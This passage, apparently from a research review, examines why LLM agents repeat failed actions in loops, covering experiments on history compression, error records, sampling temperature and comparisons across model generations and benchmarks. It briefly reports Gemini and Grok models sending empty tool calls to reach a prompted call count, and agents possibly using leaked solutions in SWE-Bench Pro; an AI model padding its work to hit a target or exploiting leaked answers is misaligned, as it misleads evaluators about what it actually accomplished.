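Many of the agents that ran out of steps had made real progress first. Gan and colleagues could analyse 40 such failures in the 25-step setting with guides. At their best point, these agents had completed 56% of the task's requirements on average. Eight had completed at least 80%, but none had completed everything. An agent on these tasks may therefore understand what is required, do most of the work and then get stuck in a loop over one missing item.

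### What agents do after a warning

Lee and Choi tested whether a warning helps an agent that might not recognize its own loop. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, it usually did not. When a detector found repetitive behaviour, the harness added a written reflection on recovery to the agent's input. The agent still repeated the exact action in 61.5% of cases, and the same type of action or the same target in 64.3%. Of the attempted recoveries, 92.8% failed.

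The reflection was often poor. For the toggle switch, it only restated the instruction to turn the switch on. A small model may give itself bad advice and may also fail to follow good advice, and the result combines both weaknesses. Lee and Choi argue that written feedback works better with large proprietary models, but they did not test one, so the 61.5% shouldn't be applied to frontier agents.

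There is also no figure for how often the agent would have repeated the action without a warning. If it would have done so 90% of the time, the warning helped considerably. The high failure rate is also hard to interpret, because agents tend to loop on tasks they would probably fail anyway.

The agent could produce other actions, but it usually chose the failed one again. When Lee and Choi sampled four possible next actions from a looping agent, all four were different in 47.7% of cases and all four were the same in 8.4%. In the clipboard example, one of the alternatives was to type the address, which offered a way out of the loop.

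In *CANDID*, when a simple rule flags a possible loop and the model confirms it, the harness samples four actions, removes those that match the loop and has the model choose from the rest. When this was the only change, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8% with 50 steps and from 33.4% to 35.4% with 100.

That is a small gain for a model that repeated its previous action in almost a third of its steps. Some of those repeats were presumably harmless, and the detector may have missed some loops. But if loops were the only problem in many failed runs, forcing a different action should have made more of them succeed. It seems more likely that many of these agents got stuck at a point where they couldn't do the task, and that a different action often led to a different failure.

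## 2026: experiments on what sets loops off

The counts from web and desktop agents show where loops occur but rarely what caused them. In 2026, several groups changed one condition at a time, such as how much of its history an agent could see, and measured how often the agent repeated itself. These comparisons can show causes, although some cover only small models.

### Shortened histories

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into interactive tasks. The agent calls functions to inspect and change the task's state, then submits an answer. In one task, it had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It called the function for finding an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. It marked the server later in the run.

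The main agent used Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding and had 30 turns per task. In one condition it saw its full history. In the others, the harness compressed the history whenever it grew past a threshold. The harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and the model itself summarized everything in between, with instructions to keep exact values, results and the actions already taken.

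| What happened to the history | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|
| Kept in full | 29.0% |
| Summarized above 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Summarized above 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summarized above 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Truncated above 4,096 tokens, with no summary | 65.3% |

The model and the 300 tasks stayed the same, so compression caused the increase. Runs with summaries at 4,096 tokens were longer (15.0 steps on average, compared with 12.2), which gave them more chances to loop, but repeats were also more common at the same point in a run. From the sixth to the tenth step, 22.3% of steps were repeats with summaries, compared with 6.8% with the full history.

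These thresholds are very low. An agent with room for hundreds of thousands of tokens compresses its history much less often, so the table doesn't show how often such an agent loops in practice.

The effect also varied between models. Summaries at 4,096 tokens raised the loop rate from 33.3% to 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44.0% of runs with its full history and in 43.7% with summaries, so lost history can't explain its loops.

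For three Gemini models, the harness summarized at 1,400 tokens because their runs were shorter. Even then, many runs ended before any compression took place:

| Model | All 300 tasks, full history | All 300 tasks, summaries | Tasks with compression, full history | Tasks with compression, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 65.5% |
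| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% | 61.9% |

In their main text, Chen and colleagues report a 2.9-fold increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 21.3% on all tasks to 61.9% on the tasks where compression occurred, which tend to need longer runs. When the same tasks are compared, the increase is 1.9-fold.

Even the 1.9 is probably too high. Looping makes a run longer and so more likely to trigger compression, which means that choosing tasks by whether compression took place favours those on which the summarized run looped. The comparison across all 300 tasks avoids this problem, although it includes short runs that compression never affected. In that comparison, the loop rate rose by about 13 percentage points for both Gemini 3.1 models but by only 2 points for Flash-Lite. The 2-point rise could easily be chance, especially as each figure comes from a single run per task.

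### Repeats of actions the agent could still see

To test whether missing records cause repeats, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's compressed runs, each ending just before the agent chose an action. They made two versions of each history, one with the record of the agent's most recent call and its result, and one without it. The model chose its next action eight times from each version. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

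This is the study's clearest causal result, because the two versions differed only in that record. However, it covers one decision by one small model and provides no direct evidence about calls made much earlier in a run.

The wording of the record made little difference. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples when given the original record, 17.6% when given a one-line statement of the call and its result instead, and 43.3% when given neither.

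With the record present, the agent could partly distinguish useful repeat calls from wasted ones. The researchers also picked 80 points where repeating a call was reasonable because the same call had already returned different results. The agent repeated the call in 51.7% of samples at these points, compared with 16.5% at points where it had looped.

Yet over whole runs, the agent often repeated calls that were still in its context word for word. It did so in 25.2% of the runs with summaries at 4,096 tokens. In another 32.1%, the only repeats were of calls that the harness had already summarized. The 25.2% is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history, which suggests that compression mainly added repeats of summarized calls.

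These figures are consistent with the low rate of immediate repeats, because a small chance at each step adds up over a run. At 3.3% per step, about a third of 12-step runs would contain at least one repeat.

Summaries that explicitly listed past actions did not stop the looping. The loop rate was 57.3% with the ordinary summary, 52.0% with a trace of every executed call, and 62.7% with a ledger of actions already tried. A small model may fail to find the relevant call among the many in a ledger, whereas in the single-decision tests the agent had one accurate note about the call in question.

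### Failure in runs with and without loops

In the compressed runs, all six models failed more often when they looped:

| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

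These are correlations, and harder tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. Two of the study's interventions give better evidence about whether the loops caused the failures.

The first, the blocker that refuses duplicate calls, cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate among executed calls from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. The test is incomplete because each refused call still used one of the agent's turns.

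Second, Chen and colleagues trained the model to prefer actions that broke loops over actions that repeated. The training pairs came from the agent's own runs, and each matched a repeat with the first later action that broke the loop. Qwen3-8B's average run fell from 15.0 steps to 4.7 and its loop rate fell to 6.1%, but it still solved only 25.9% of the tasks, so most of its looping runs would apparently have failed anyway.

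The same kind of training did raise success for the larger Qwen models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. Fewer loops may have helped, but the training also changed other behaviour. When the researchers placed the 8B model at points where it had looped, it submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time after training, up from 3.6% before. The larger models' gains could therefore come partly from better decisions about when to stop.

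### Long tasks and a rewritten memory

Compression also led to repetition in much stronger models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that involve answering questions from files, databases, documents and the web. The models ranged from the small GLM-4.7-Flash to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then among the newest available.

In the compaction setting, the agent receives a working memory instead of its full history. An extra model call rewrites this memory after every step to list the goal, the work done, the values computed so far with the evidence for them, and open questions. Sourati and colleagues ran each agent with and without this memory, keeping its tools, instructions and limits the same.

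One question was which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. Without compaction, GPT-5.5 answered in five to seven calls. With compaction, the agent recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions verifying it.

On DataClaw, a benchmark of business questions about messy company data, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs with compaction reached at least 100 model calls, while none did without it. Compaction caused the longer runs, but a run of 100 calls isn't necessarily a loop. If the count includes the calls that rewrite the memory, a run needs only about 50 steps to reach 100.

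The count of identical actions is more direct evidence. Compaction raised the share of runs with an identical repeated action by 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 12 for GPT-6 Astra and 10 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The problem is therefore not confined to small models, although some of the repeated actions may be useful checks.

Loops were also more common on longer tasks. With compaction on, GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks that require one to three steps and in 70% on tasks that require eleven or more. Sourati and colleagues do not restate which definition of a loop they used for these two figures. The figures come from different tasks, so they show only a correlation, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to loop whatever the cause.

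The researchers then examined what best predicted whether a run would loop. They scored each predictor by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen looping run above a randomly chosen run without a loop. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictor of looping with compaction | AUC |
|---|---|
| How long the agent's run on the same task was without compaction | 0.79 |
| How much computation the task requires | 0.76 |
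| The agent's habits without compaction | 0.50 |

Researchers in one 2026 study conclude that loops start when a task makes the model keep track of many intermediate values. This is plausible, but tasks with more values also take longer, and the researchers did not vary the number of values and the length of the task separately.

The agents' habits did affect the kind of repeat. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 re-checked a value that was still in working memory in 81% of their repeated actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash did this in only 14% of theirs, and mainly repeated actions to fetch information that a rewrite had dropped.

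In another setting, the researchers gave agents a description of the data that stayed outside the working memory, so a rewrite could not delete it. Compaction raised GPT-5.5's share of runs with at least 100 calls by 10.7 percentage points without the description and by 1.6 with it. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the increase was 34.6 points without the description and 25.4 with it. The description thus helped proportionally more with GPT-5.5, the model that was re-checking values it had kept. These results don't fit neatly with the expectation that a better memory helps with lost information but not with needless re-checking. The description may have made GPT-5.5 more willing to accept its answer, since other agents in the study stopped checking the data when they had a description of it.

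### A failed call in view

Gumaan tested whether the usual record of a failed call, including its error message, discourages a model from making the same call again. The tests covered six models, all very small by current standards (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), in a simulated office with 12 tools.

For each test, Gumaan took a correct call and introduced an error, such as a missing argument or a tool name with an extra "s". The measure was how the probability of writing this faulty call changed once the transcript recorded its failure:

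G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here C is the context before the failure, a is the faulty call and o is the error message. G is positive if the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

It was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.4, or about −1 per token of the call. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 6% to 54%. These percentages compare only the four candidates, so they don't show how often the agents would have repeated the call. Under greedy decoding, the models would have reproduced the faulty call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

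Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate its effect from that of the call. About 83% of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying text from their context, regardless of what the environment returned. The effect per token was about the same in a second test on repairing Python programs, where the error messages came from Python itself.

Other changes to the transcript support this explanation. The table shows how each one changed the log-probability of repeating the call, compared with the usual transcript. A negative number means a repeat became less likely.

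| Change to the transcript | Average effect | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Error message cut to a category name | −0.28 | No |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 | No |
| Instruction not to repeat a failed call | +0.07 | No |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +0.71 | Yes |
| The same call fails twice | +3.33 | Yes |
| A short description replaces the failed call | −13.22 | Yes |

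The description gave the error type but omitted the call. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so removing the copied text mattered more than explaining the mistake.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 tasks, with six steps per task and greedy decoding. It now made its own mistakes:

| Set-up | Failed actions that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
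|---|---|---|---|
| Usual transcript | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Usual transcript and an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Description in place of the failed call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Failed step deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Usual transcript, earlier failed calls blocked | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description, earlier failed calls blocked | 7% | 4% | 33% |

The paper concludes that telling the model not to repeat itself doesn't reduce repetition. Gumaan attributes this to the instruction having to compete with the forbidden text, which is still in the context. The test of probabilities supports this, but the free runs are less clear. On matched tasks, the instruction lowered the repeat rate by 17 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −44 to +12, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The instruction did raise the success rate, for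 reasons the study doesn't identify.

Deleting the failed step was meant to reduce repetition but increased it. The repeat rate reached 80%, close to the maximum of about 83% for a six-step run. The deletion left the agent with the same context as before, so under greedy decoding it was nearly certain to choose the same action again. Random sampling would have given it some chance of choosing a different one.

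Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, but the change shouldn't be a copy of the failed call. The description meets both conditions. With it, the repeat rate was about half the usual rate, but with only 24 tasks, that reduction could be chance. Blocking earlier failed calls clearly affected repetition but not the number of tasks solved. Many of the agent's other errors were unrelated to loops. For instance, in 18% of its actions it wrote prose where the harness required a call.

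These results seem at first to contradict those of Chen and colleagues. In the office tests, a record of the call made a repeat more likely. But in CodeGym, at points where the agent later looped, Qwen3-8B chose the call in 73.7% of samples before first executing it and in 4.9% immediately afterwards.

The most likely explanation for the different results is that the calls differed in how probable they were to begin with. Gumaan supplied mistakes that none of the models would have written under greedy decoding, so copying could only make them more likely. Chen and colleagues used calls that their agent had chosen itself, and the record showed that it had already made them. When Gumaan's agent made its own mistakes, deleting the record increased repetition there too. The studies also differ in model size and in whether the calls had failed, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

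The copying effect may be weaker in large models. It shrank as model size increased in SmolLM2, the only family Gumaan tested at more than one size. If the trend across all six models continued, the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan advises against using the figure as a prediction. The experiments therefore establish a cause of repetition only in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and the results from free runs come from a single model with half a billion.

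### Observations that do not change

An agent may also repeat itself because nothing it sees has changed, as when a click has no effect on a web page. Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied this possibility in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, using a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has to discover these hidden rules by trial and error and move a target part within 20 steps.

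On a real robot, OpenAI's o1 model solved the puzzle in 80% of trials whether it received plain camera images, images with depth information or an exact description of the parts. With plain images, it reached that rate after 11 steps, compared with 15 for the exact description, even though it often misread the images. Each condition had only ten trials, so this difference is weak evidence.

Zenkri and Brock therefore ran 210 simulated trials with GPT-4o, by then an old model, and falsified some of the results the agent received. They reversed results with a set probability, so a part that had stayed in place could appear to have moved. They tested seven probabilities from 0% to 60%.

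GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials with accurate information. Its success rate peaked at about 66% when 40% of the results were false, then declined as that percentage increased. Loops occurred in about 80% of trials with accurate information. That share fell by roughly 26% when 40% of the results were false, then rose again as more were false. Success rates tended to be lower in conditions with more looping (a correlation of −0.69).

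The researchers controlled the noise, so the change in success is evidence that noise affects success. It is less certain that the noise worked by breaking loops. Success may instead have reduced the number of loops, because an agent that solves the puzzle early has fewer steps in which to repeat itself.

The definition of a loop adds to this problem, because Zenkri and Brock count any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in a trial. With only four parts to choose from, an agent picking at random for 20 steps would meet this definition about three-quarters of the time. The 80% rate without noise is therefore not much above chance for a full-length trial.

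Zenkri and Brock suggest that loops arise because a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged and gives the agent no new reason to try something else. They did not test this explanation separately, and the noise falsified the results of successful moves as well as making failed moves look different. To isolate the cause, researchers could alter the observations only after failed moves and count repeats over the same number of steps.

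### Sampling temperature

More random choices should help an agent leave a loop. Qiu and colleagues found some evidence for this in agents built on diffusion language models. Lower sampling temperature, which makes choices less random, went with more retries in 21 of 24 comparisons. This pattern is unlikely to be chance unless the comparisons overlap heavily. However, the result may not carry over to most agents, because their models produce text differently from diffusion models.

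Chen and colleagues' result with Qwen3-8B went in the other direction. When they raised the temperature from zero to 0.7 in the runs with summaries, the loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%. With a penalty on repeated tokens, another way to make output more varied, the rate was 65.7%. Each setting had only one run per task, so the increase at 0.7 could be partly chance, but the loop rate didn't drop as expected with either change.

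The two results may be compatible, because randomness could shorten loops without preventing them. Qiu and colleagues count retries, which fall if randomness ends a long loop sooner, whereas the CodeGym loop rate counts any run with at least one repeat. Runs at a temperature of 0.7 were also about two steps longer on average, which gave the agent more chances to repeat an earlier call.

### Repeated reasoning

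Agents might also loop because their reasoning has stalled. In the joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues found that one model made the same call three times in a row in 28.9% of its samples, and another did so in 12.4%.

Seah and colleagues' figures for repeated reasoning and repeated calls differed widely for the same model, which suggests that repeated reasoning alone is a poor guide to repeated actions. If stalled reasoning were the main cause of repeated calls, models that often restated their reasoning should also have repeated their calls most often. This evidence is only correlational. To test for causation, researchers could replace an agent's restated plan with a new one, leave the record of its actions intact, and check whether the next call changes.

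## How loop frequency has changed across model generations

A fair comparison of looping in an old model and a new one requires the same tasks, harness and counting rule. If any of these changes, the loop rate can rise or fall even if the models are equally prone to looping. The shares of 23.4% for SWE-agent's edit loops in 2024 and 29% for BrowserForge-4B's repeated clicks in 2026 therefore can't show whether loops became more common. A few studies come closer to a fair comparison.

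### GPT-4 and o1 on software tasks

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, has compared the failures of two OpenAI models released about a year apart. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers ran models on software and research tasks that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They then sampled failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and by o1, from late 2024. They read each run and gave it a single label:

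| Reason for failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The first label covers failures in which the agent kept repeating an action that made no progress, such as running a command that gave the same error each time, without trying another approach. It accounts for 39% of GPT-4's failures and 6% of o1's. The samples are small, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 400 comparisons.

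However, the two models used different harnesses. GPT-4 proposed one command at each step, and its harness executed it. At each step, o1 proposed six possible commands, three based on a plan and three ignoring it. It then scored each command twice, and the harness executed the one with the highest average. This could have prevented some loops, because a repeated command was executed only if it scored higher than the other options. METR changed the harness because o1 had seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback, so o1 might well have repeated itself more in GPT-4's harness.

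Task difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop in looping. Since o1 solved more tasks, its failures were on harder ones, and harder tasks should cause more loops if they have any effect. But o1 also gave up early in half of its failed runs, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. An agent that submits an unchecked answer after ten steps has few chances to loop. Lee and Choi found a similar trade-off on OSWorld, where OpenCUA-7B looped less than the Qwen models but more often stopped too soon. Looping may therefore have fallen partly because a larger share of failed runs ended early.

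METR also had contractors read all the runs on five groups of tasks where newer models did much better. The researchers concluded that early models often failed to correct even trivial mistakes and went into loops, and that models from GPT-4o onwards were better at recovering. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix the error and eventually gave up. An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got stuck while editing a file, and its attempts left indentation errors and duplicate methods, but it then rewrote the whole file, which worked.

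GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all ran in the basic harness, so o1's harness can't explain this difference. But the researchers gave examples without counts, and they chose these tasks because newer models did better on them. A rule that flags several failed edits in a row might also count both runs as loops, even though only one agent recovered.

Some repetition may have become less obvious instead of disappearing. On one computer-security task, agents often failed to open a file because they specified the wrong text encoding. Even the best models then guessed one encoding after another, although a standard command would have identified the right one. Each guess was different, so a count of exact repeats would be zero.

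### The same repetitive history for every model

Two agents that take different first steps on the same task then face different situations, which makes their later decisions hard to compare. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *MIRAGE-Bench* by testing single decisions. They ran agents on existing benchmarks and saved each agent's full context just before a likely mistake. They then gave the saved context to each model and asked for the next action. They also had o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, edit some of the saved contexts to create more test cases.

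In one group of cases, from SWE-bench, WebArena and WorkArena, the history already contained repeated actions, and the agent was supposed to recognise the repetition and try something else. In a second group, the history contained actions that the environment had explicitly marked as wrong. In a third, the agent's last action had not had the expected effect. o4-mini judged the answers as faithful, incomplete or clearly unfaithful to the context.

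The results include three pairs of older and newer models, all now well out of date. The table shows the share of answers that the judge considered clearly unfaithful:

| Older and newer model | Repetitive history | History with marked errors | Expected change did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B → Llama 3.3 70B | 59.1% → 43.8% | 37.1% → 37.7% | 56.4% → 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.8% → 33.3% | 29.1% → 32.5% | 46.2% → 26.9% |
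| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% → 32.5% | 25.3% → 18.5% | 39.0% → 20.5% |

With a repetitive history, the newer Llama did better than its predecessor, the newer Gemini did about the same, and the newer Claude (3.7 Sonnet) did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat its predecessor in both of the other groups, so it was not worse in general at responding to its context. These results don't show steady improvement from one release to the next, at least over the few months to a year between the models in each pair.

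Even the small gain for Gemini disappears under Zhang and colleagues' other measure, an average score that gives partial credit for incomplete answers, such as continuing to explore without making progress. On repetitive histories, this score fell from 0.641 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.630 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The judge, o4-mini, was only moderately reliable. Its labels matched human labels on 75.6% of 160 sample answers. When it judged the same answers again with random sampling, its new labels matched its earlier ones 82% to 85% of the time. Errors of that size could easily explain a difference of 1.5 percentage points. They are less likely to explain the 15-point gap between the Llama models, unless the judge mislabeled one model's answers more often than the other's.

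Giving every model the same repetitive history is a cleaner test than comparing whole runs because it removes differences in how the agents reached that point, how long their runs lasted and whether a harness stopped them. But it doesn't measure how often a model starts a loop. Suppose model A starts a loop in 20 of 100 runs and has a 25% chance of continuing it at each further step, while model B starts one in only 5 of 100 runs but has a 50% chance of continuing. B would do worse on the test but would loop in fewer runs and make fewer repeats overall.

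The saved histories may also contain actions that the tested model would never have chosen. Gumaan's experiments with very small models suggest this matters, because a record of someone else's mistake made those models more likely to copy it. A model could therefore fail the test by copying one of these actions, even if it rarely repeats its own.

Differences between models of the same generation were about as large as those between generations. GPT-4o mini gave an unfaithful answer to 43.5% of the repetitive histories and GPT-4o to 34.5%. Size made less difference in the Qwen2.5 family, where the rate was 35.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 31.2% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

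DeepSeek-reasoner, which works through a problem at length before answering, had the lowest rate, 21.3%. DeepSeek-chat, the same company's standard model, had a rate of 41.7%. Results for both models are incomplete because some contexts were too long for them. Still, o1 was also a reasoning model, and training models to reason may have reduced repetition more than the passage of time alone would suggest.

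### Loops in puzzles with hidden rules

In *OdysseyArena*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair comparison over whole runs. They ran every model four times on each task, using the same harness and the same counting rule throughout. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor Gemini 3 Pro Preview (both since superseded), GPT-5, and open models with as few as 4 billion parameters.

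They counted loops in two of the benchmark's four environments. In one, the agent has to switch on a set of lights, but each switch works only when certain other lights are on or off. The agent has to work out these conditions within 200 steps. In the other, it has 120 steps to get a Python project running by installing compatible versions of its packages, although installing one package can change or remove another.

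Xu and colleagues recorded the state of the environment at each step, such as which lights were on or which package versions were installed. They counted a loop when an agent immediately repeated an action in the same state and made no progress. Their loop ratio is the number of actions in these loops divided by the total number of actions across all runs.

This rule suits the lights puzzle because the puzzle's conditions stay fixed during a run, so a switch that has just failed will fail again until the agent changes another light. An immediate retry is therefore always wasted, unlike a second click on a slow website, which may work.

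Models with higher loop ratios solved fewer tasks, and the leading commercial models generally solved the most. Together, these results fit the idea that looping declines as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 44% of the lights puzzles on average, compared with 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the relationship may come from how the ratio is calculated, however. A successful run ends early, while a failed run can continue to the step limit. Suppose two models each attempt 30 lights puzzles. For both models, solved runs take 40 steps, of which 5% are repeats, and failed runs take 200 steps, of which 30% are repeats. A model that solves 20 puzzles then has a loop ratio of about 23%, while one that solves 5 has a ratio of about 29%. The stronger model appears less prone to loops only because it has fewer long, failed runs.

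Even the most successful model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, repeatedly tried invalid actions despite clear negative feedback in 13 (28%) of the 47 failed runs that Xu and colleagues read. A run could have several labels, and the most common was limited exploration (38 runs), meaning the agent settled on an explanation too early and did not test alternatives.

The puzzles were difficult because their rules were hidden. When the instructions included the rules, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 solved every lights puzzle. An agent that doesn't know the rules and has no new theory to test may have little reason to choose one switch over another, so it can retry one that has already failed.

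A rule that looks only for immediate repeats misses an agent that keeps turning the same light on and off, because the state changes every time. *TIDE* (2026), by several of the same researchers, presents an algorithm for finding longer cycles. It compares each state with earlier ones in the run. When a state recurs, the steps since its last appearance form a possible loop, and the algorithm checks that they don't contain a shorter cycle.

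Counting returns to the same state would also catch agents that word their actions differently but keep ending up in the same place. This method is harder to apply to coding, because reading a file doesn't change the project. If the state included only the project's files, an agent that read ten different files in a row would count as returning to the same state ten times, although it learned something new from each file.

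### Lost progress in 154,000 coding runs

The largest dataset covers much newer models. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, from seven families. They used one harness with small adjustments for each family, and each model attempted every task in a benchmark five times.

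They did not measure loops directly. Their closest measure is backtracking, which is how much of a correct solution the agent has written and then lost. After each step, their software compares the agent's changes with known correct fixes for the same bug:

D = 1 − |P ∩ F| / |F|

Here P is the set of changes the agent has made, and F is the set in whichever correct fix is closest. D starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent's code contains the whole fix. Backtracking at a given point in a run is

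B = D − M

where M is the lowest value that D has reached so far. If an agent writes six of the ten lines in a fix, D falls to 0.4. If it then deletes two of them, D rises to 0.6 and B is 0.2. Gupta and colleagues average B over all runs.

On SWE-bench Verified, average backtracking peaked at 0.047 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.014 for Claude Opus 4.6, although both solved the same share of tasks. At that peak, Gemini runs were missing, on average, less than 5% of a fix they had already written. On Deep-SWE, a benchmark with larger repairs, backtracking was close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7.

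A model with low backtracking may still loop often. Devstral Small sent 183 failed edits for one file, which would add nothing to B because they changed nothing. Rereading a file or rerunning a search doesn't affect B either. Even a loop of successful edits can fail to show up in B if the agent keeps adding and removing code that isn't part of the correct fix.

Backtracking can also be useful. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro deliberately reversed a change, found a second bug as a result, and solved the task. An agent that backtracked like this once would score worse than one that repeated a failing command until its budget ran out.

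Gupta and colleagues also found that Opus 4.6 wrote its patch in a single edit in 70% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 77%. The repeated rewriting that Yang and colleagues observed with GPT-4 Turbo could therefore have occurred in only a minority of these runs, though the figures may leave out some failed attempts. The software tracks only edits that the harness accepted, so an agent could have tried several times before its one recorded edit.

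The dataset can't show a trend from its oldest models to its newest because the models weren't all tested on the same tasks. In the main results, 21 models ran on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a set of terminal tasks. The other 17, including all the newest ones, ran on Deep-SWE. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.047 and Grok 4.7's near-zero value could therefore come from the tasks as much as from the models.

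### Repeated calls caused by a prompt

Gupta and colleagues also saw models repeat actions for reasons unrelated to being stuck. To make Claude models rely more on tools and less on lengthy reasoning, they gave them a target, such as at least 50 tool calls. Claude responded well, but Gemini and Grok models given the same prompt often sent empty tool calls until they reached the target. The empty calls stopped when the researchers told the models to use tools as much as possible, without giving a number.

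A rule that flags identical calls would count many of these empty calls as loops. If an evaluator had developed the prompt on Claude and used it unchanged for every model, Gemini and Grok would have appeared far more prone to looping than they did when their instructions contained a different sentence.

Comparing models in the same harness can favour the model it was designed for, but adapting the harness to each model introduces another difference between them. Grok 4.20, for instance, did poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files and better with separate ones. The best approach may be to test each model in both a common harness and one adapted to it, and check whether the ranking changes.

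### What changed besides the models

As agents have improved, researchers have given them longer tasks. In 2022, Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps per question, while the main OdysseyArena tasks allow up to 200. Longer runs can hide a drop in looping if one repeat is enough for a run to count as looping. Suppose an old model repeats itself on 3% of steps and a new one on 0.3%, with each step independent of the others. About 37% of the old model's runs would contain a repeat if they lasted 15 steps, and about 45% of the new model's would if they lasted 200.

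Stop rules can cut loops short, so benchmark figures may understate how long agents would have continued. This may be true of older figures too, because WebArena and part of AgentBench already had stop rules.

Better feedback may matter more. When an edit succeeds, Gupta and colleagues' harness shows the agent exactly what changed, so the agent has less need to reopen the file. When the text to be replaced occurs more than once, the harness explains the problem and helps the agent be more specific. An older model would probably have repeated itself less in this harness too, so comparing published figures would attribute the harness's improvement to the newer model.

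Newer models may also find shortcuts in a task. Gupta and colleagues found that the public version of SWE-Bench Pro includes later changes to each project, which can contain the solution. They estimate that this raised success rates by up to 6.9% for the affected models. An agent that finds the answer there needs less trial and error, so it has fewer chances to loop.

The choice of models biases the comparison in the other direction. Much of the detailed work on loops in 2026 used small open models, which are cheap to run and which researchers can retrain. Gumaan, Tang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all did most of their tests with models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than the leading models of the same year. Sorting studies by date would therefore mix the effect of progress in leading models with the effect of a shift towards smaller models in research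 on loops.

### Whether loops fade or return

This evidence may mean that loops become less common as models become more capable. The best support is the drop in loops from 12 of 31 GPT-4 failures to 2 of 32 o1 failures, and the OdysseyArena results also support this. Albayaydh and colleagues report that METR attributes the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from errors, which is consistent with this interpretation.

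The decline has exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than its predecessor on repetitive histories, and on SWE-Bench Pro the judge found more loops for Claude Sonnet 4 than for the much weaker Qwen3 32B. Some successful runs also contain repetition, including most of those by Gemini 3 Flash on IT outages. Newer models may be better than older ones at leaving a loop but nearly as likely to repeat a step once.

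Alternatively, loops may return whenever tasks become long enough. In the coding tests that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed, performance fell faster the longer a conversation went on, as agents reread files and repeated failed calls. GPT-5.5, working from a rewritten memory, also looped far more on long tasks than on short ones.

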